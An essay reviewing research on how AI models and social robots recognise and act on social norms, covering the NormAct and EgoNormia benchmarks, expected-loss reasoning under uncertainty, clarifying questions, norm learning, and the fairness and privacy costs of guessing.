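The EgoNormia and NormAct findings seem to conflict on why models fail. Rezaei and colleagues read the models' written reasoning for 100 questions. They attributed more than 70% of the errors to normative reasoning and fewer than 25% to perception, which suggests that models can see well enough but need better norms. Zhao and colleagues found that facts about the scene helped far more than retrieved norms did, which seems to suggest the opposite.

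Most of the conflict disappears if we distinguish seeing an object from noticing that it matters. In one NormAct scene, a tap has been left running, and a robot could fail in several ways.

| What goes wrong | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| It doesn't detect the tap | looks elsewhere for water |
| It detects the tap but doesn't notice that the running water matters | washes its hands and leaves |
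| It notices the waste but doesn't know the norm | leaves the tap for someone else |
| It knows the norm but puts the task first | hurries off to finish the job |

Rezaei and colleagues appear to reserve "perception" for failures like not detecting the tap, and they list misreading the situation among the normative failures. In one of their examples, o3-mini mistook housework for entertainment and missed that the women needed help. To avoid this error, the model needed to recognise that the women were working, rather than learn that people should help with heavy work.

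In NormAct, the models could easily tell which objects were present because they received a list of everything visible and a second image with every object numbered. The description of relevant facts identified what mattered, such as the running water, so the models did not have to notice it themselves. Both studies are therefore consistent with the idea that models can detect most objects but often fail to notice which ones affect what they should do.

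*EgoGapBench* (2026) gives some further support. In a pilot with 543 EgoNormia questions, the researchers added an extra option describing something a person was doing in the clip. Models often chose it, and their accuracy fell, while adding a random action had no such effect. In a restaurant, a model might tell a customer to carry plates because a waiter is carrying them, without recognizing that this is the waiter's job.

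The retrieval results also conflict less than they seem to. Rezaei and colleagues found that retrieval raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 49.2% on questions not used for retrieval, compared with 41.3% for randomly chosen examples. They searched with a full description of the new scene and retrieved the correct actions from the five most similar scenes. Zhao and colleagues searched NormBank's roughly 150,000 entries using only the task, the visible objects and the location, and nobody checked whether the five results were relevant. A search for "wash hands, sink, soap" may not return a rule about running water.

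The poor result for NormBank doesn't show that knowing norms is unimportant, because the specific rule was also a norm in words and it helped more than anything else. In the mug experiment by Abrams and colleagues, a list of nine norms brought GPT-4.1 close to a perfect score, because each scene called for something on the list. *NormGym* (2026), which tests whether models can work out a norm by interacting with others, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol both completed the task and followed the norm 90.7% of the time when it was given the right norm. Models seem to find it much harder to pick the relevant norm than to follow it, though in NormAct they still violated the norm in more than a third of trials when given the specific rule.

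The evidence that noticing is the main difficulty is incomplete. Some of the scene descriptions in NormAct did more than list facts. The bedroom description told the model that it needed "to consider whether you should enter", which comes close to stating the norm. A fairer test would also give the model a plain description of the whole room, with the running tap listed among the towels, tiles and toothbrushes. If compliance stayed near 22% with that description and rose only when someone pointed out the tap, noticing would clearly be the problem.

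Zhao and colleagues' labels for individual errors are weaker evidence than their comparison of different kinds of help. GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels, and one of the researchers, who could see them, agreed with 81% of a sample. Even when the instructions stated the norm, GPT-4o-mini labelled 12.5% of trials as failures to recognise it.

Every NormAct scene was also meant to show the evidence the model needed. That makes NormAct a good test of whether a model notices evidence, but real homes don't always show everything a robot needs to know. A robot could notice the open door, the bed and the ball, and know that people usually keep out of each other's bedrooms, but still have no way to see whether this family minds.

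## How to act when the context is uncertain

A robot that can't tell whether a family minds visitors in a bedroom still has to go in or stay out. The standard rule in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the facts are uncertain, is to pick the act with the lowest *expected loss*. To calculate an act's expected loss, the robot assigns a number to how bad the act would be in each possible context, multiplies each number by the probability of that context, and adds up the results.

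### Is that Nina on the bench?

Suppose Omar sees a woman from behind on a park bench and thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she is his friend Nina. If she is a stranger, sitting close to her does 10 units of harm. If she is Nina, leaving a wide gap will seem cold and do 2 units of harm. All these numbers are invented.

| | If she is Nina (0.7) | If she is a stranger (0.3) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
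| Sit close | 0 | 10 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Leave a gap | 2 | 0 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 |

Omar should leave a gap, even though she is probably his friend Nina. If *p* is the chance that she is, sitting close is better only when 10(1 − *p*) is less than 2*p*, so *p* must be above 10/12, or about 0.83.

Under the same rule, weak evidence can be enough to justify going closer. Suppose the woman has slumped over and may have collapsed or may just be asleep. If the harm of staying away from someone who has collapsed is 90 and the harm of disturbing someone who is asleep is 10, Omar should go to her whenever the chance of a collapse is above 10%.

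Omar could also call out "Nina?" from the path. If her answer settles the matter, he will do the right thing either way, and his expected loss falls from 1.4 to zero. So calling out is worthwhile if the harm it does is less than 1.4, for example if it would only slightly startle a stranger. An answer would be worth most, about 1.67, if the chance that she is Nina were 0.83, because the two acts would then be equally good. At 0.99 it would be worth only 0.1, so he might as well sit down without asking.

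Most clues leave some doubt. Suppose Omar looks at her coat, and this clue is right 80% of the time, for friends and strangers alike. It will point to Nina in 62 of 100 cases, and she will be Nina in 56 of those 62, or about 90%. So he sits close if the clue points to Nina and leaves a gap if it points to a stranger. His expected loss is now 0.06 × 10 + 0.14 × 2 = 0.88, which is 0.52 less than before.

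| How often the clue is right | Expected cost | What the clue is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.40 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 70% | 1.32 | 0.08 |
| 60% | 1.40 | 0 |

A clue that is right 60% of the time is better than a coin toss, but it doesn't help here because Omar would leave a gap whatever the clue indicated.

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, sketch a related rule for robots. As in Malle's earlier work on conflicting norms, the robot would choose the act with the least serious violations, but it would also consult a supervisor before some trade-offs. They treat efficiency as a mild norm, so that the robot can weigh saving time against being polite. The robot would be penalized for violations but not rewarded for compliance, because otherwise it would keep accumulating rewards for things like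 not hitting objects. They had not yet tested the design, and the rule doesn't weight each violation by the chance that the robot has misread the context.

### What to do instead of guessing

Leaving a gap is a cautious default. Such defaults work well when one mistake is much worse than the other. They work badly when caution can do serious harm, as with the woman who may have collapsed, or when neither act is clearly the cautious one. For example, a guest offered a second helping may seem greedy for accepting or ungrateful for refusing.

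Omar could also start with a step he can take back, such as sitting at the far end, looking at her face, and moving along if she is Nina. If the delay counts as a loss of 0.3, his expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, much lower than if he guessed. Some acts can't be undone. If Tom tells the manager about Maya's epilepsy, he can't take it back if she objects. A trial step also depends on other people showing what they think. In the survey by Rai and colleagues, most people expected a stranger who saw a violation to do nothing, so silence is weak evidence of approval.

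People often ask for more information when they judge one another's stories. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people ask whether they behaved badly, a reader can answer "INFO" if the verdict depends on missing details. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) gives language models the same option for stories from the forum. For shorter scenarios, it makes them choose "good", "wrong" or "acceptable", so they can't answer that they need more information.

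Asking doesn't help if the other person is unconscious, or if they say "of course I don't mind" out of politeness. It can also reveal private information. If Tom asks the team whether they know about Maya's epilepsy, they learn from his question that she has it. And nobody asks about a fact if they haven't noticed that it matters, a common failure among the models in NormAct.

Copying the people nearby takes little effort and often works, but it can mislead. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, describe a newcomer who sees a group talking at a library's checkout counter and wrongly concludes that talking is allowed throughout the library. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, point out that cheating is common although few people would call it permissible.

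People may also be doing what they want rather than what a norm requires. If everyone in a park buys ice cream, they probably just like it, but if everyone walks the long way round a lawn, there may well be a rule. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) models this kind of reasoning by treating a norm as a constraint that everyone in the same context shares. Its predictions closely matched the norms people inferred in two scenarios.

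Someone who copies others may also be following a norm for a group they don't belong to, as when a customer follows the staff behind the counter. *Rational learners and parochial norms* suggests that people may infer from evidence which group a norm covers, without needing a built-in tribal bias.

If the people nearby disagree, Omar has nobody obvious to copy. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes how people reacted when they learned that others were divided over a moral case. One participant became less certain because the split was almost 50/50. Another wrote, "I'm not swayed by other people's opinions." Disagreement among others seems a better reason for doubt if they know the custom than if they don't.

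### Choosing which question to ask

If someone has offered another person a cup of coffee, asking who it was for is much more useful than asking when it happened, because offering coffee to a colleague is kind but offering it to a toddler is irresponsible. Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) built ClarifyDelphi, an early system that learned to tell useful questions from less useful ones by using the moral judgments of the Delphi model.

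During training, one model wrote a question and another wrote two possible answers, one meant to strengthen the usual verdict and one meant to weaken it. Software added each answer to the original situation, and Delphi estimated the probabilities that the result was bad, okay or good. The reward for the question was larger the more the two sets of probabilities differed, as measured by *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. This is 0 when the sets are identical and, in the units used here, 1 when they don't overlap. The probabilities below are invented.

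| Question | Possible answer | Bad | Okay | Good | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was it for? | a toddler | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| | a colleague | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| When was it? | in the morning | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| | in the afternoon | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | |

Paid workers then judged ClarifyDelphi's questions about 500 situations by trying to think of one answer that would support their own verdict and another that would reverse it. On a scale from 0 to 1 for allowing both, its questions scored 0.44, compared with 0.37 for plain "why" questions and 0.34 for questions from the same kind of model without the rewards.

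A rival method generated questions with 14 different openings and kept the one with the largest divergence. Its answers reversed Delphi's verdict more often than ClarifyDelphi's did (33% against 25%), but its questions scored only 0.35 with people, probably because Delphi sometimes changed its verdict for no good reason. For example, Delphi approved of practising the drums at 12:15 but not at 12:30, so a question about the exact time could have received a high reward.

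Newer models may have the same problem. According to *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), shifting a story's perspective reversed the models' verdicts 21% to 27% of the time. Edits meant to push the verdict towards blame or innocence reversed it 9% to 12% of the time. When a question reverses a model's verdict, the question may be about an important fact, or the verdict may merely have been unstable. Checking the questions with people, as Pyatkin and colleagues did, helps to tell these cases apart.

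ClarifyDelphi's reward also leaves out most of Omar's calculation: how likely each answer is, how harmful a mistake would be, and how annoying the question is. If only one cup of coffee in a thousand goes to a toddler and that mistake does 100 units of harm, the answer is worth 0.1 units, however far apart the two verdicts are. The system was built to choose which question to ask, but a machine that lives with people also has to decide whether a question is worth asking.

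### Keeping track of how much one knows

Omar's 0.7 could come from a thousand similar sightings or from a hunch. Sarathy and colleagues wanted robots to distinguish these cases, so they represent each belief about a norm as an interval between 0 and 1. The interval runs from the support for the norm to 1 minus the support against it. Its centre is an estimate of how far people endorse the norm, and its width shrinks as evidence comes in.

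Their method moves the interval part of the way towards what each new observation supports. The table below applies a simplified version, which gives each new observation a weight of 10%, to the question of whether a library permits talking.

| Evidence | Interval |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 |
| Ten people in a row show that it does | 0.65 to 1 |
| Ten people alternately show that it does and doesn't | 0.31 to 0.66 |

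The last two intervals are equally wide because both rest on ten observations, but only the first clearly supports one answer. An interval's width is easy to confuse with its position. In one of their own examples, Sarathy and colleagues describe the interval from 0 to 0.3 as narrow and the interval from 0.3 to 0.6 as wider. Both are 0.3 wide, but the second is close to the middle.

A robot could also give more weight to a librarian or a printed sign than to a running child, but this helps only if it can recognise a librarian.

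A probability range can show whether more evidence about similar cases would change a decision. If Omar knew only that the chance was between 0.6 and 0.75, he would leave a gap at any value in that range, so a better estimate wouldn't change what he does. Calling out "Nina?" still could, because the answer would be about this woman rather than about women who look like Nina.

### Learning from what people say

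A robot can rarely learn a prohibition by watching, so it may need someone to tell it. Olson and Forbus built a system that learns norms from plain English sentences. It uses "People never eat on the bus" to record how common the act is, and "You should not eat on the bus" to record whether people approve of it. These two records correspond to Bicchieri's empirical and normative expectations. Because the system stores them separately, it can represent cheating as both common and wrong.

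Olson and Forbus also discuss a child who sees another child throw peanut shells on a restaurant floor while nobody objects. Throwing shells might be required there or merely allowed. Their method, which Sarathy and colleagues also use, can assign evidence to "required or allowed" without dividing it between the two. The watching child can then drop some shells without believing that it would be rude not to.

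Malle and colleagues propose a game in which a robot suggests what it would do and people correct it. For example, a nurse's assistant robot might plan to walk straight into a patient's room because the door is open. A teacher could correct the context (this isn't the patient's room), add a norm (the robot needs a doctor's permission), or change the priorities (announcing itself matters more than getting in quickly). Since the game takes place in text or virtual reality, mistakes harm nobody. The robot could also point out when its teachers contradict each other, which could be useful to a hospital, even if awkward.

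### Explaining a deviation

People who break a norm for a good reason often explain themselves. Someone who takes a call in a meeting might say it was from their sick father. In *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues simulated software agents that explain themselves in this way. Their system, Poros, decides whether a phone should ring when an agent is at home, in a meeting, at a party, in a library or in an emergency room.

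Each call has fixed payoffs for the person called, the caller and anyone nearby. The table adds these up for a call during a meeting, with one bystander who hears no explanation.

| Call | Answer | Ignore | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, from family | 1.00 | −0.50 | answer |
| Casual, from family | 0 | 0.50 | ignore |
| Urgent, from a stranger | 0.50 | −0.25 | answer |
| Casual, from a stranger | −0.50 | 0.75 | ignore |

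Ajmeri and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. Some followed fixed norms, some also learned from others' approval and disapproval, and the third kind, called Poros agents, explained their actions by revealing who had called and whether the call was urgent. The share of agents who saw an action as complying with the norms was about 52% with fixed norms, 61% to 64% with approval and disapproval alone, and 82% to 83% with explanations.

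The improvement is partly built into the simulation. A bystander in a meeting normally loses 1 point when someone answers a phone, but in the Poros version the bystander gains 1 point if they would have answered too. Real colleagues may accept the excuse and still lose their train of thought. The simulated agents also never lie. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest that future agents might tell white lies, such as saying that a son is in hospital when he is in drug rehabilitation, and people who expect such lies have less reason to believe an explanation.

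Poros agents also always explain themselves, which Ajmeri and colleagues admit could threaten privacy. Tom shouldn't excuse a missed meeting by telling everyone about Maya's seizure. He could say a friend was ill, which gives them a reason to forgive him without revealing the diagnosis.

Agents also did badly when they gave bystanders more weight than themselves. They ignored calls they should have answered, and the share of their actions that others saw as complying with norms fell to 48%, even with explanations.

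### A robot that reads distance

Designers can give a robot rules about distance without fixing exact boundaries. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) uses *fuzzy logic*, in which something can belong to two categories to different degrees. Two metres might count as a medium distance to a degree of 0.7 and as a short one to a degree of 0.5. The robot lowers its voice at a short distance, which it treats as a sign of a personal conversation, and speaks louder when someone is far away.

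In one test, 25 people each talked to two versions of a small humanoid robot, one that only chatted and one that followed social rules. They rated the rule-following version as behaving more appropriately, and this was the largest difference in the study. They were also more willing to follow its advice, but their trust in it was not significantly higher, although the abstract mentions greater trust. The study asked more than 60 questions, so about three would probably have shown a significant difference by chance.

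The rule about distance was less successful. Participants had to tell the robot a secret, and the designers expected some of them to lean in, but none moved significantly closer. A cue that works between friends may not work between a person and a tabletop robot. The robot had to rely on key words instead of distance. It responded correctly to 18 of the 20 people who attempted the task, but it also gave the same response at the wrong moment nine times.

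In a separate simulation, Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested whether a robot could learn the distances of a new society. The robot already knew, for example, that work calls for a "high" distance, but had to learn what people there count as high. A high distance averaged 2.5 m in one invented society and 3 m in the other. The robot could start adjusting a category after ten examples of the same type of situation. It ended up almost as accurate with 20% of the situations mislabeled as with all of them labeled correctly.

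This is encouraging because the distance people want from strangers differs between real countries. But the simulated people followed the same rules the robot had started with, so it never had to discover that a rule was missing. It also learned how far people stand from each other, and they may want a robot to keep a different distance. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad cite earlier work in which robots used fuzzy rules to choose a distance suited to a person's culture or preferences, though they call such studies preliminary. A stronger test would let a robot approach people it doesn't know, adjust when they step back, and ask them whether it got the distance right.

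### Who pays for the mistakes

Suppose Omar meets 100 women who each have a 0.7 chance of being a friend. Always leaving a gap would do less total harm than always sitting close (140 units rather than 300), but all of that harm would fall on the 70 or so who are his friends. Similarly, a home robot that greeted its owner as a stranger every morning would be safe but rather dismal to live with.

Asking is more worthwhile if the robot remembers the answer. A question with a penalty of 5 isn't worth asking to avoid a penalty of 1.4 once, but if the answer still holds, the avoided penalties add up to more than 5 by the fourth meeting. The robot should therefore ask the people it lives with and use a default for people it passes once. If it never asked again, however, it would miss changes such as friends falling out.

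A system that remembers answers can ask fewer questions, which also addresses much of the complaint that constant questions are rude. A waiter who asked before every movement would be worse than one who occasionally took a plate too soon. Pyatkin and colleagues limited their system to three questions, mainly because its summaries got worse after that, and found that the first two usually brought out the most important facts. The content of the questions matters too. When told that Ben was travelling alone, their system asked why. The answer could change the verdict, but Ben might reasonably think it was none of a machine's business.

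Guessing from appearance spares people a question but can be worse than asking. The robot in the SONAR experiment treated anyone as its superior if its camera detected a captain's hat. The hat was among the objects on the table, and in 11 cases the robot switched to its deferential manner at the wrong time. It also had a rule to call a captain "Sir", which would be wrong for a woman.

A fixed threshold can make a small bias much larger. Suppose a system estimates a 0.9 chance that two people know each other if they are of the same ethnicity and 0.7 if they aren't. The estimates differ by 20 points, but with Omar's threshold of 0.83, the system treats every same-ethnicity pair as friends and every other pair as strangers. Even if its estimates are accurate on average, it would keep mistaking a mixed-race couple for strangers.

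Correct guesses can do harm too. If two colleagues haven't told anyone that they are a couple, a robot that moves one of them so they can sit together reveals it to everyone in the room. Designers can count this harm among the risks of acting on a guess. They can also keep the robot from inferring relationships unless its task requires it. This seems better to me because the robot can't reveal a guess it hasn't made.

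Expected harm is also a poor substitute for consent. A carer who is 95% sure that an old man wouldn't mind still shouldn't open his post without asking, because only his agreement permits it, however likely he is to give it. We could count opening post without permission as so great a harm that the calculation always forbids it, but then we would be choosing the number to fit a judgement we had already made.
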